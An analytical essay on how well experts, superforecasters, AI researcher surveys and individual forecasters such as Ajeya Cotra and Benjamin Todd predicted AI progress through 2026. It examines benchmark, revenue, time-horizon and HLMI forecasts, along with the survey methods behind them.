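The forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, failed furthest ahead of its deadline. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, which the institute counts as saturation. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI systems had therefore passed the experts' median for 2030 more than four years early. Since a record can't fall, the experts'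 median is at least 19 points too low and the public's is at least 44 points too low.

The benchmark's ceiling also flatters the experts, since a median of 75% left room for a miss of at most 25 points.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts were probably low as well. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. Respondents to AI Digest's survey the previous winter had given a median of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, although partly by luck. The typical LEAP panelist therefore seems to have expected less progress, over a longer period, than this self-selected group of AI enthusiasts had.

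### A Millennium Prize Problem within a year

In the second wave, panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

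In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the LEAP question resolves "yes", a forecast of 60% will have a Brier score of 0.16, the top quarter of experts will score 0.04 or better, and the bottom quarter will score 0.49 or worse.

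By that measure the median expert did fairly well, but the score ignores the timing. About 15.3 years remained between the survey and the end of 2040. If the 60% probability had been spread evenly over that period, so that the chance was the same every year, the annual chance *h* would satisfy

$$1-(1-h)^{15.3}=0.60, \qquad h\approx 0.06$$

The median expert's answer therefore implied about a 6% chance of a solution in the first year, and OpenAI published one about a year after the survey. The same calculation gives about 10% for someone who answered 81%. Both figures are probably too high, because most people expect AI to improve and would have put less of the probability in the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

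One early "yes" doesn't prove that the panel's long-range forecasts are generally too slow, because the question could not have resolved "no" before 2040. The mathematics result is still more informative than most early resolutions, since FrontierMath scores rose far faster than the panel expected over the same months. But the two results amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because a system that can do research-level mathematics will do well on both.

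### Work hours and an outdated starting point

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Todd gives the 2025 result as 5.7%, so the forecast was 1.7 percentage points too low. The question resolves using a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or a similar study chosen by an expert panel, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market on the same question.

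The survey probably caused this miss by giving a starting figure of 2%, which came from an early version of the study. A revised version put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. On that basis, AI use had already passed the median forecast for 2025 before the panel existed.

The panel expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%. From the revised starting figure of 4.1%, it rose to 5.7%, a factor of only about 1.4. If the experts had started from 4.1% and expected the same doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, 2.5 points too high. They underestimated the level of AI use but may well have overestimated its growth rate. The overestimate is uncertain because the revised range for 2024 includes 5.7%.

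An outdated starting figure also caused about half of the revenue error in AI Digest's 2025 survey. Better data would have reduced that underestimate without reversing it, but might have turned the underestimate on work hours into an overestimate.

### Two problems out of fifteen

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a forecast of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

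A reader objected, in a comment on the institute's post, that the test contained only 15 problems. When the survey opened, each of the four best models had solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader argued that AI as a whole had therefore advanced from three problems to five, less than the rise in the record from one to five suggests.

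The percentages are unreliable because there are only 15 problems, each worth 6.7 percentage points. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. If the 15 problems are treated as a random sample of similar ones, a score of five out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58%, which just excludes the forecast.

The objection helps the forecasters less than it first appears to. Existing models had already solved three problems between them, so the median expert was predicting that the best single model a year later would still not match their combined total. The rules also count the best score by any one system, and that record increased fivefold.

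Todd reports a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. This is compatible with the institute's 33%, which was only a minimum for the eventual result. On a set of 15 problems, 53% would be eight correct answers, so another model or another run most likely solved three more than GPT-5.2 did. The benchmark's questions change over time, so a different set could also explain the gap. The forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low based on the 33% figure and at least 39 points too low based on the 53% figure.

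A quarter of the superforecasters forecast a score of at least 60% by 2030, much higher than the median forecast. The institute said it wanted to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this one and see what they predict about other subjects. That could show whether some people are consistently better at forecasting AI, even if the panel's median doesn't improve.

### Forecasting AI's own forecasting

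The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters still led by a modest margin in October 2025, and that the best AI system, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

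For Wave 5, which the institute published in February 2026, panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The superforecasters expected this soonest, with a median forecast of 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

Many of the superforecasters on the panel didn't think it would mean much if an AI system passed the superforecaster score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their reservations from the full report. The superforecasters' score comes from one set of questions answered in 2024, while AI systems answer new ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to figures helps a machine. The institute also tests many systems every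 two weeks, and one panelist pointed out that a system would eventually pass the score by chance.

By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets. The institute called this parity rather than outperformance because the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

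If AI only has to match superforecasters, all three groups predicted this too late, with superforecasters off by about two years, experts by four and the public by seven. If AI has to be clearly better, the question is still open, and the superforecasters' prediction of 2028 could prove right. Superforecasters were closest in either case, unless AI now stalls for several years. They also knew this subject unusually well, since the benchmark measured their own skill.

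Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the human scores came from people who worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given, so a high score on market questions may come from copying those prices.

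Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this second objection. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had evaluated by August 2026 had beaten the market prices, once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This supports the suspicion that the market questions are a weak test of independent judgement, but the problem applies equally to the human score, so it gives no reason to think that the superforecasters were better than Cassi's system.

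The strongest support for parity comes from a separate contest with up-to-date human forecasts. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by significant margins in three of the four rounds from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In the summer of 2026 they led by only 0.26 points per question, which is far from significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The blogger Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human scores.

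### Revenue, and a time horizon the panel nearly saw in three weeks

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had already reached $100 billion by July. How badly they missed depends on when they answered, because their forecast implied that revenue would triple from about $30 billion at the start of the year, or rise by about two thirds from $55 billion in spring. Either way, the forecast is too low unless revenue falls before the question resolves on 31 December.

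The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times in five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

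These forecasts imply a rate of growth. From 20 April to 31 December is 255 days, so for the experts

$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{255\text{ days}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)}\approx\frac{255}{1.18}\approx 216\text{ days}$$

or about seven months. The superforecasters' median also implies about seven months, and the public's a little over eight. Traders on Manifold, by comparison, expected METR's time horizons to double about every 3.9 months in 2026.

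On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had more than doubled since the survey opened and was already above the public's median. It needed to rise by only another 10% over almost eight months to reach the experts' 3.4 hours. If it had continued to double every seven months from 3 hours and 6 minutes, it would have been about 6.6 hours by the end of the year.

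Records rise in jumps when companies release new models, and a long pause can follow, so the first 18 days don't show that AI had started improving at that pace. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, presumably because he counts from the model's announcement rather than from METR's measurement. In that case, the panelists were partly forecasting how METR would measure a model that some of them had already heard of. Those who answered in the last three days could have known the result.

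The final error is still uncertain. The final value will be at least the 3.1 hours that Mythos reached, and in late October Todd thought it was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. A value of 6 hours would make the experts' forecast too low by a factor of almost 1.8. METR's switch to new tasks in November further complicates the measurement.

The panel's longer forecasts suggest that many experts expected a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an AI system a 50% chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings. At the seven-month pace that the same group expected for 2026, AI would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. Taking until the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, and the public said 2037.

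The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no panelist holds both views. Some panelists may also have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks reliably. But if the panelists gave consistent answers, either their forecasts for 2026 assumed unusually fast growth or their forecasts for later years assumed growth that was too slow, and the Mythos result counts against the first explanation.

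In the 2025 waves, superforecasters generally expected less AI progress than experts. They gave a significantly lower forecast in 26% of comparisons and a higher one in 4%. In 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts on both ForecastBench and the METR questions. This reversed the pattern in XPT, where superforecasters expected slower progress than experts on all four AI questions. Superforecasters may have learned from earlier misses, but the questions also changed, and Todd still found that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

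### The one repeated question

In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question for the first time. It asked panelists to estimate AI's impact on society by 2040, as it had about nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025. Both times, panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effects. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

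Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and the institute calculated an average level from the answers. The table includes only people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose because the increases outweighed the decreases. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8.

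The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In XPT, four months of debate had hardly brought the groups closer. Nine months of news about AI may have been more persuasive than other people's arguments, although the LEAP question and many of the participants were different from those in XPT.

Panelists revised these forecasts, but nobody can tell before 2040 whether the new ones are more accurate. The superforecasters will have moved in the wrong direction if AI turns out to be a technology of the decade, and in the right direction but not far enough if it turns out to be a technology of the millennium. The scale also requires a judgement about historical importance, so people may still disagree about the answer in 2040.

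The panel's near-term record gives some reason to think it was sensible to revise forecasts towards greater impact. But rapid progress on benchmarks needn't bring equally large changes to society. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The best test would be to have the same people forecast something like FrontierMath twice, with an outcome in between. LEAP is well designed for this, but has not yet published such a comparison.

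### Predicting the panel's own vote

Another question in the first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

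Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. That percentage isn't the same as the probability of the scenario. Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so would someone who sees a 23% chance that AI will progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

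The two numbers would be similar if panelists were certain to agree in 2030 about what had happened, but they disagree even about the present. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which includes AI that can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One critic considered that scenario extremely ambitious. The institute replied that people could choose "slow" as the nearest match even if they expected less progress than the scenario described.

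The institute accepted the criticism about probabilities and corrected its report and launch summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. If the average answer rises in a later round, for example to 35% in 2027, it could mean that experts consider rapid progress more likely, or only that they expect more of their colleagues to describe the same progress as rapid.

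This method lets the institute score, and pay for, forecasts about something as vague as the general state of AI, but panelists dropping out can affect the outcome as well as the forecasts. In the eighth wave, panelists estimated when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, under a strict definition that requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. If sceptics leave the panel in the meantime, a majority could declare AGI earlier without AI being any more capable.

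Wave 10, on the benefits of AI, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and seems to be the latest with published results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions no repeated questions among its main findings. As of early December 2026, the institute does not seem to have published a formal accuracy report for LEAP. The scores so far come from its own comments on individual questions and from Todd, who chose which forecasts to discuss and might have picked the most striking misses.

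A full report could also test calibration on questions unrelated to benchmarks. In Wave 4, for example, the median expert gave a 50% interval of $13 million to $21 million for the value per employee of leading AI companies in 2026. Panelists also forecast how many of the largest technology companies' new hires that year would have little experience, and how much electrical capacity the world's biggest data centres would have.

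## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of AI researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones, from single tasks to all human work. Each round surveys a new sample of researchers, so a change in the forecast could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered.

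In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, compared with only two conferences in 2022. About 15% answered, and the organisers paid many of them $50 for taking part, with no reward for accuracy. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to respond.

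The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
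|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The one-year change is too small to mean anything. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave that year's date as 2059, and minor corrections to the code and data later moved it by the same amount, to 2060.

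The fourth survey took place in December 2024 and had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts released the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Its full title adds "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecast dates generally moved earlier again, though they seem to have moved later for at least one important milestone.

### How three answers become a date

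Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Half say how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half say how likely the milestone is within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is a gamma distribution, which rises from 0% towards 100% as the years pass. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year:

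$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the probability that person *i* gives to the milestone being feasible by year *t*. The survey's "median" date is the year in which the average of these probabilities, *F(t)*, reaches 50%, not the date given by the median respondent. If three people give a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of being feasible by 2040, the average is 35%, while the median answer is 10%.

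Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to test how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Some of the resulting curves fit poorly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. When Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that matched all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed. The worst errors were always at the 10% or 90% point, which probably explains why the median date was so stable.

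The method of combining individual forecasts matters much more. Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. This narrowed the combined forecast, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. A few respondents who think a milestone is very likely soon can pull up the mean in the early years, and a few who doubt it will ever happen can hold it down in the later years, but neither group has much effect on the median. Adamczewski preferred the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

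### Tasks against occupations

In 2023, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents forecast full automation later than HLMI. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also take "occupations" to include physical work but "tasks" to mean mostly mental work, or may forecast when employers will adopt AI, although they were instructed not to.

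Whether people are given fixed probabilities or fixed periods also has a large effect on their forecasts. In 2023, people given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away on average, while people given fixed periods put it 34 years away. Adamczewski's tables show the same pattern in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median person asked when HLMI would become 50% likely said 20 years, but the median person asked how likely it was within 20 years said 30%. For full automation, the median answer was 70 years when people were asked about a 50% chance, and 10% when they were asked about the next 50 years.

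Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions into a single forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He was only moderately confident that combining them was right. He also found that people had reported the HLMI date of 2047 far more widely than the occupation date, which was much later.

| Comparison | Difference in the date of a 50% chance |
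|---|---|
| HLMI in 2023 against HLMI in 2022 | 13 years earlier |
| Fixed periods against fixed probabilities, HLMI in 2023 | 17 years later |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast against HLMI in 2023 | 26 years later |
| Occupations against tasks in 2023 | 69 years later |

The shift between surveys is therefore smaller than the effect of changing the question. This makes it unwise to rely on 2047 as a date, but the shift may still be real. The organisers asked almost identical questions in both years, used both versions of each and weighted them equally, so most of the framing effect should cancel out when the surveys are compared. Even the 2023 respondents who were asked about fixed periods, and who gave the later dates, put HLMI less than 37 years away, the 2022 survey's overall estimate.

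The cancellation isn't perfect, because the gap between tasks and occupations shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023. The forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13. As proportions of the time remaining, the two revisions were almost the same. The time left fell by 37% for HLMI, from 38 years to 24, and by 35% for full automation, from 142 years to 93. Whichever question they answered, researchers in 2023 seem to have expected the milestone in about a third less time than researchers in 2022 had.

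The 2023 forecast gave an earlier date for a 50% chance of full automation than the 2016 forecast did, but a later date for a 10% chance. Researchers therefore considered very early full automation less likely than they had in 2016.

### Did the researchers change, or their views?

The most obvious change in who answered was the expansion from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found no notable effect on opinion. Geography mattered more, as respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did and were somewhat less likely to answer the survey. But even if the 2022 sample had included none of them and the 2023 sample had included only them, that would explain only about 11 years of the 13-year difference between the two surveys' forecasts. Any realistic change in their share would explain far less.

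Other kinds of selection are harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. A constant bias would affect the dates in both years without changing the gap between them. To produce a 13-year change, the bias would have to grow a great deal within fourteen months. ChatGPT might have made enthusiasts keener to answer, but it seems more likely to have changed researchers' expectations.

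Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048. Few seem to have realised how far apart they were, since only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

### The milestones that can be scored

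HLMI has not arrived, so its date can't yet be scored. The survey's more specific tasks are a better test. The 2023 survey included 39 of them, each with about 250 forecasts, and 32 had also been in the 2022 survey. The median dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. If each date had been equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of at least 21 moving earlier would have been about 1 in 18. The evidence of a general change is modest, and weaker than this calculation suggests, because forecasts for similar tasks tend to move together.

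The typical forecast for a specific task moved one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were expected much sooner than HLMI. If a task was six years away in 2022 and researchers cut the remaining time by 36%, its date would have moved about one year earlier by the next survey. The typical task revision was therefore about what one would expect if researchers had shortened all their forecasts by a similar proportion.

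The table gives the year in which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%, and how things stood in early December 2026.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2027 (2022 survey), 2025 (2023) | 2023 or 2024, sooner than forecast |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 (2023) | 2026 at the latest, sooner than forecast |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), about 2054 (2024) | 2026, sooner than forecast |
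| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier (2023) | Disputed |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help | 2028 or earlier (2023) | Disputed |
| Write a song indistinguishable from a hit artist's | 2028 or earlier (2023) | Disputed |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 (2023) | Disputed |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 (2023) | Disputed |
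| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 (2023) | Still open |

AI managed three of these tasks sooner than forecast and none clearly later, while five are disputed. The count is less one-sided than it looks because tasks forecast for distant dates can so far only reveal underestimates of AI, as with Metaculus questions that have distant deadlines. Any overestimates will most likely involve physical tasks, such as wiring a house or folding laundry, and may take years to show up.

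The two mathematics results are also almost the same result, because a system that can solve famous open problems can prove publishable theorems. The researchers expected publishable theorems five years before a solution to a long-standing problem. They got the order right, but both forecasts were about two decades too late.

### Loose wording

The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it. The first success marks only the latest date by which the task became feasible, so many forecasts that were too late missed by more than they appear to.

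The unsolved mathematics problem shows how much difference this makes. The survey's example is a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd puts the median forecast in the December 2024 survey at about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. If OpenAI or a similar laboratory could have begun the necessary work a year before it succeeded, the task was already feasible in September 2025, nine months after the survey.

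Whether AI has completed other tasks is more open to dispute. Judges could call a song indistinguishable from a hit artist's if it fools casual listeners, or only if it fools devoted fans. A "high-quality" machine-learning paper could be one that reviewers accept at a conference or one that other researchers build on. AI may have already reached both milestones by the looser standards but still be years away by the stricter ones. Software agents can probably build a payment site and fine-tune a model by now, but the median forecasts for those tasks could have been any year up to 2028, so success in 2026 might have been early, late or on time.

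Even the Python task, which sounds simple, has no agreed date. AI may have met the survey's description in 2023 and certainly had by 2024, so a forecast of 2025 was one or two years too late. The organisers kept all the original tasks in later surveys whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them, so some respondents may have been giving future dates for things AI could already do. These respondents may not have known about the latest systems, or may have read the tasks more strictly than the organisers did.

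### Earlier, but closer?

The researchers' revised forecast for the Python task was closer to the outcome. Their 2022 forecast was three or four years too late, and their 2023 forecast only one or two. Some of that improvement came from the shorter horizon. By October 2023 AI could already do the task, or nearly could, so the researchers were slow to account for this progress when they still put it two years away.

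The forecast for the unsolved mathematics problem became less accurate between 2023 and 2024. Researchers in 2023 expected a solution in 27 years, or about 2050. Those in 2024 expected one in about 2054, although they had seen another year of progress and the solution was less than two years away. The four-year difference could be partly noise, because only a few hundred people answer each question and the samples differ. But both forecasts were more than two decades too late, which is too large an error to be explained by noise.

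The 2023 forecast of 2047 for HLMI will prove closer than the 2022 forecast of 2060 if HLMI arrives before about the middle of 2053. If it arrives much sooner, as happened with mathematics, almost any shift towards earlier dates will have been an improvement, even one that owed more to excitement about ChatGPT than to better judgement. On the evidence so far, researchers shortened their timelines by about a third after one remarkable year, but did not work out which abilities would arrive first. Only their forecast for Python has demonstrably moved closer to the outcome.

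## Forecasters who scored and revised their own predictions

A few forecasters have published predictions under their own names, graded them and then made new ones, often explaining their reasoning. Readers can follow one person from a wrong prediction to the next forecast, whereas the researcher survey can't show whether any individual learned from a mistake. But these records are short, and the forecasters usually chose their own questions and graded their own predictions.

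### Ajeya Cotra's two opposite misses

Cotra, who now works at METR, answered AI Digest's survey in December 2024. When she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, she found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because she answered before OpenAI announced o3. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far below the actual $30.5 billion. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's practical value, and she felt she had done so herself in earlier years.

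The same post contained her forecasts for 2026, including a median of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon. By March, that forecast already looked much too low. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so only one more doubling in ten months was needed to reach 24.

Cotra's explanation of her 24-hour forecast doesn't support the idea that she overcorrected after learning that her earlier forecasts had been too high. She began with the record of 4 hours 49 minutes and the trend since 2019, in which time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. That implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She then raised the figure to 24 because growth might have sped up recently, whereas someone compensating for past overestimates would have lowered it.

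Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index was likewise the existing record plus about a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year. Her January review may still have made her more cautious than she realised, but the simpler explanation is that she extrapolated the recent trend and progress then accelerated.

Her past error is more likely to have influenced her revenue forecast. She had learned that the survey's starting figure was probably too low, and that revenue had grown about fivefold in 2025. She described her 2026 median of $110 billion as another fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, so her published forecast was lower than her reasoning implied.

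In March she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In January her 80th percentile had been about 40 hours. Either her January range was too narrow or her March revision was too large. She had good reasons to revise, since Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. But the measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November may prevent a clean test of the new figure.

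Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, giving five a probability of about 80% and five a probability of about 20%. In August, a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them five months early.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
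| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-standard short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as one of her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

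She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked results. Several people replied that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper, but she considered her forecast beaten "in spirit".

Her probabilities may still prove well calibrated. They implied that AI would manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. If that happens, her average Brier score will be 0.16, the score a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from probabilities of 80% and 20%. But ten tasks are too few to show whether she was well calibrated or somewhat too cautious.

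The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of it, and they scored the birthday party differently. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. In January, people she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too high, but lowering the ones on mathematics would have made them less accurate.

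### Benjamin Todd's two corrections

Todd's March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 included figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In October 2026, he wrote that about three of these figures were on track and three or four were too low. He didn't consider the figures formal forecasts.

His formal record comes from LEAP. AI passed his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, and did the same with his forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The share of work hours assisted by AI in 2025 fell within his interval. He counts three forecasts as inside his intervals and two as misses, both far too low, but two of the three are apparently on questions that are still open.

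Todd blames two mistakes. The first was hedging. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace.

His second mistake was to think of benchmark gains in percentage points. Going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are a doubling. He had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. Doubling stops making sense at high scores, since 60% can't double, so forecasters often use log odds instead:

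$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the share of problems solved. On FrontierMath, the rise from 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025 was a gain of about 3.5 in log odds, and the rise to 94% by September 2026 was a gain of about 3.1. The 2026 gain surprised many people, but on this scale it was slightly smaller than the previous one, although it took nine months instead of about thirteen. A forecaster who thought in percentage points would have had trouble predicting either gain.

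Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is hard to confirm because one of his two large misses was on the LiveCodeBench Pro question, which LEAP asked at the end of 2025, either just before the correction or just after it.

His clearest later forecast is from spring 2026, when he predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. This forecast will probably be much more accurate than the panel's median, but the question hasn't resolved.

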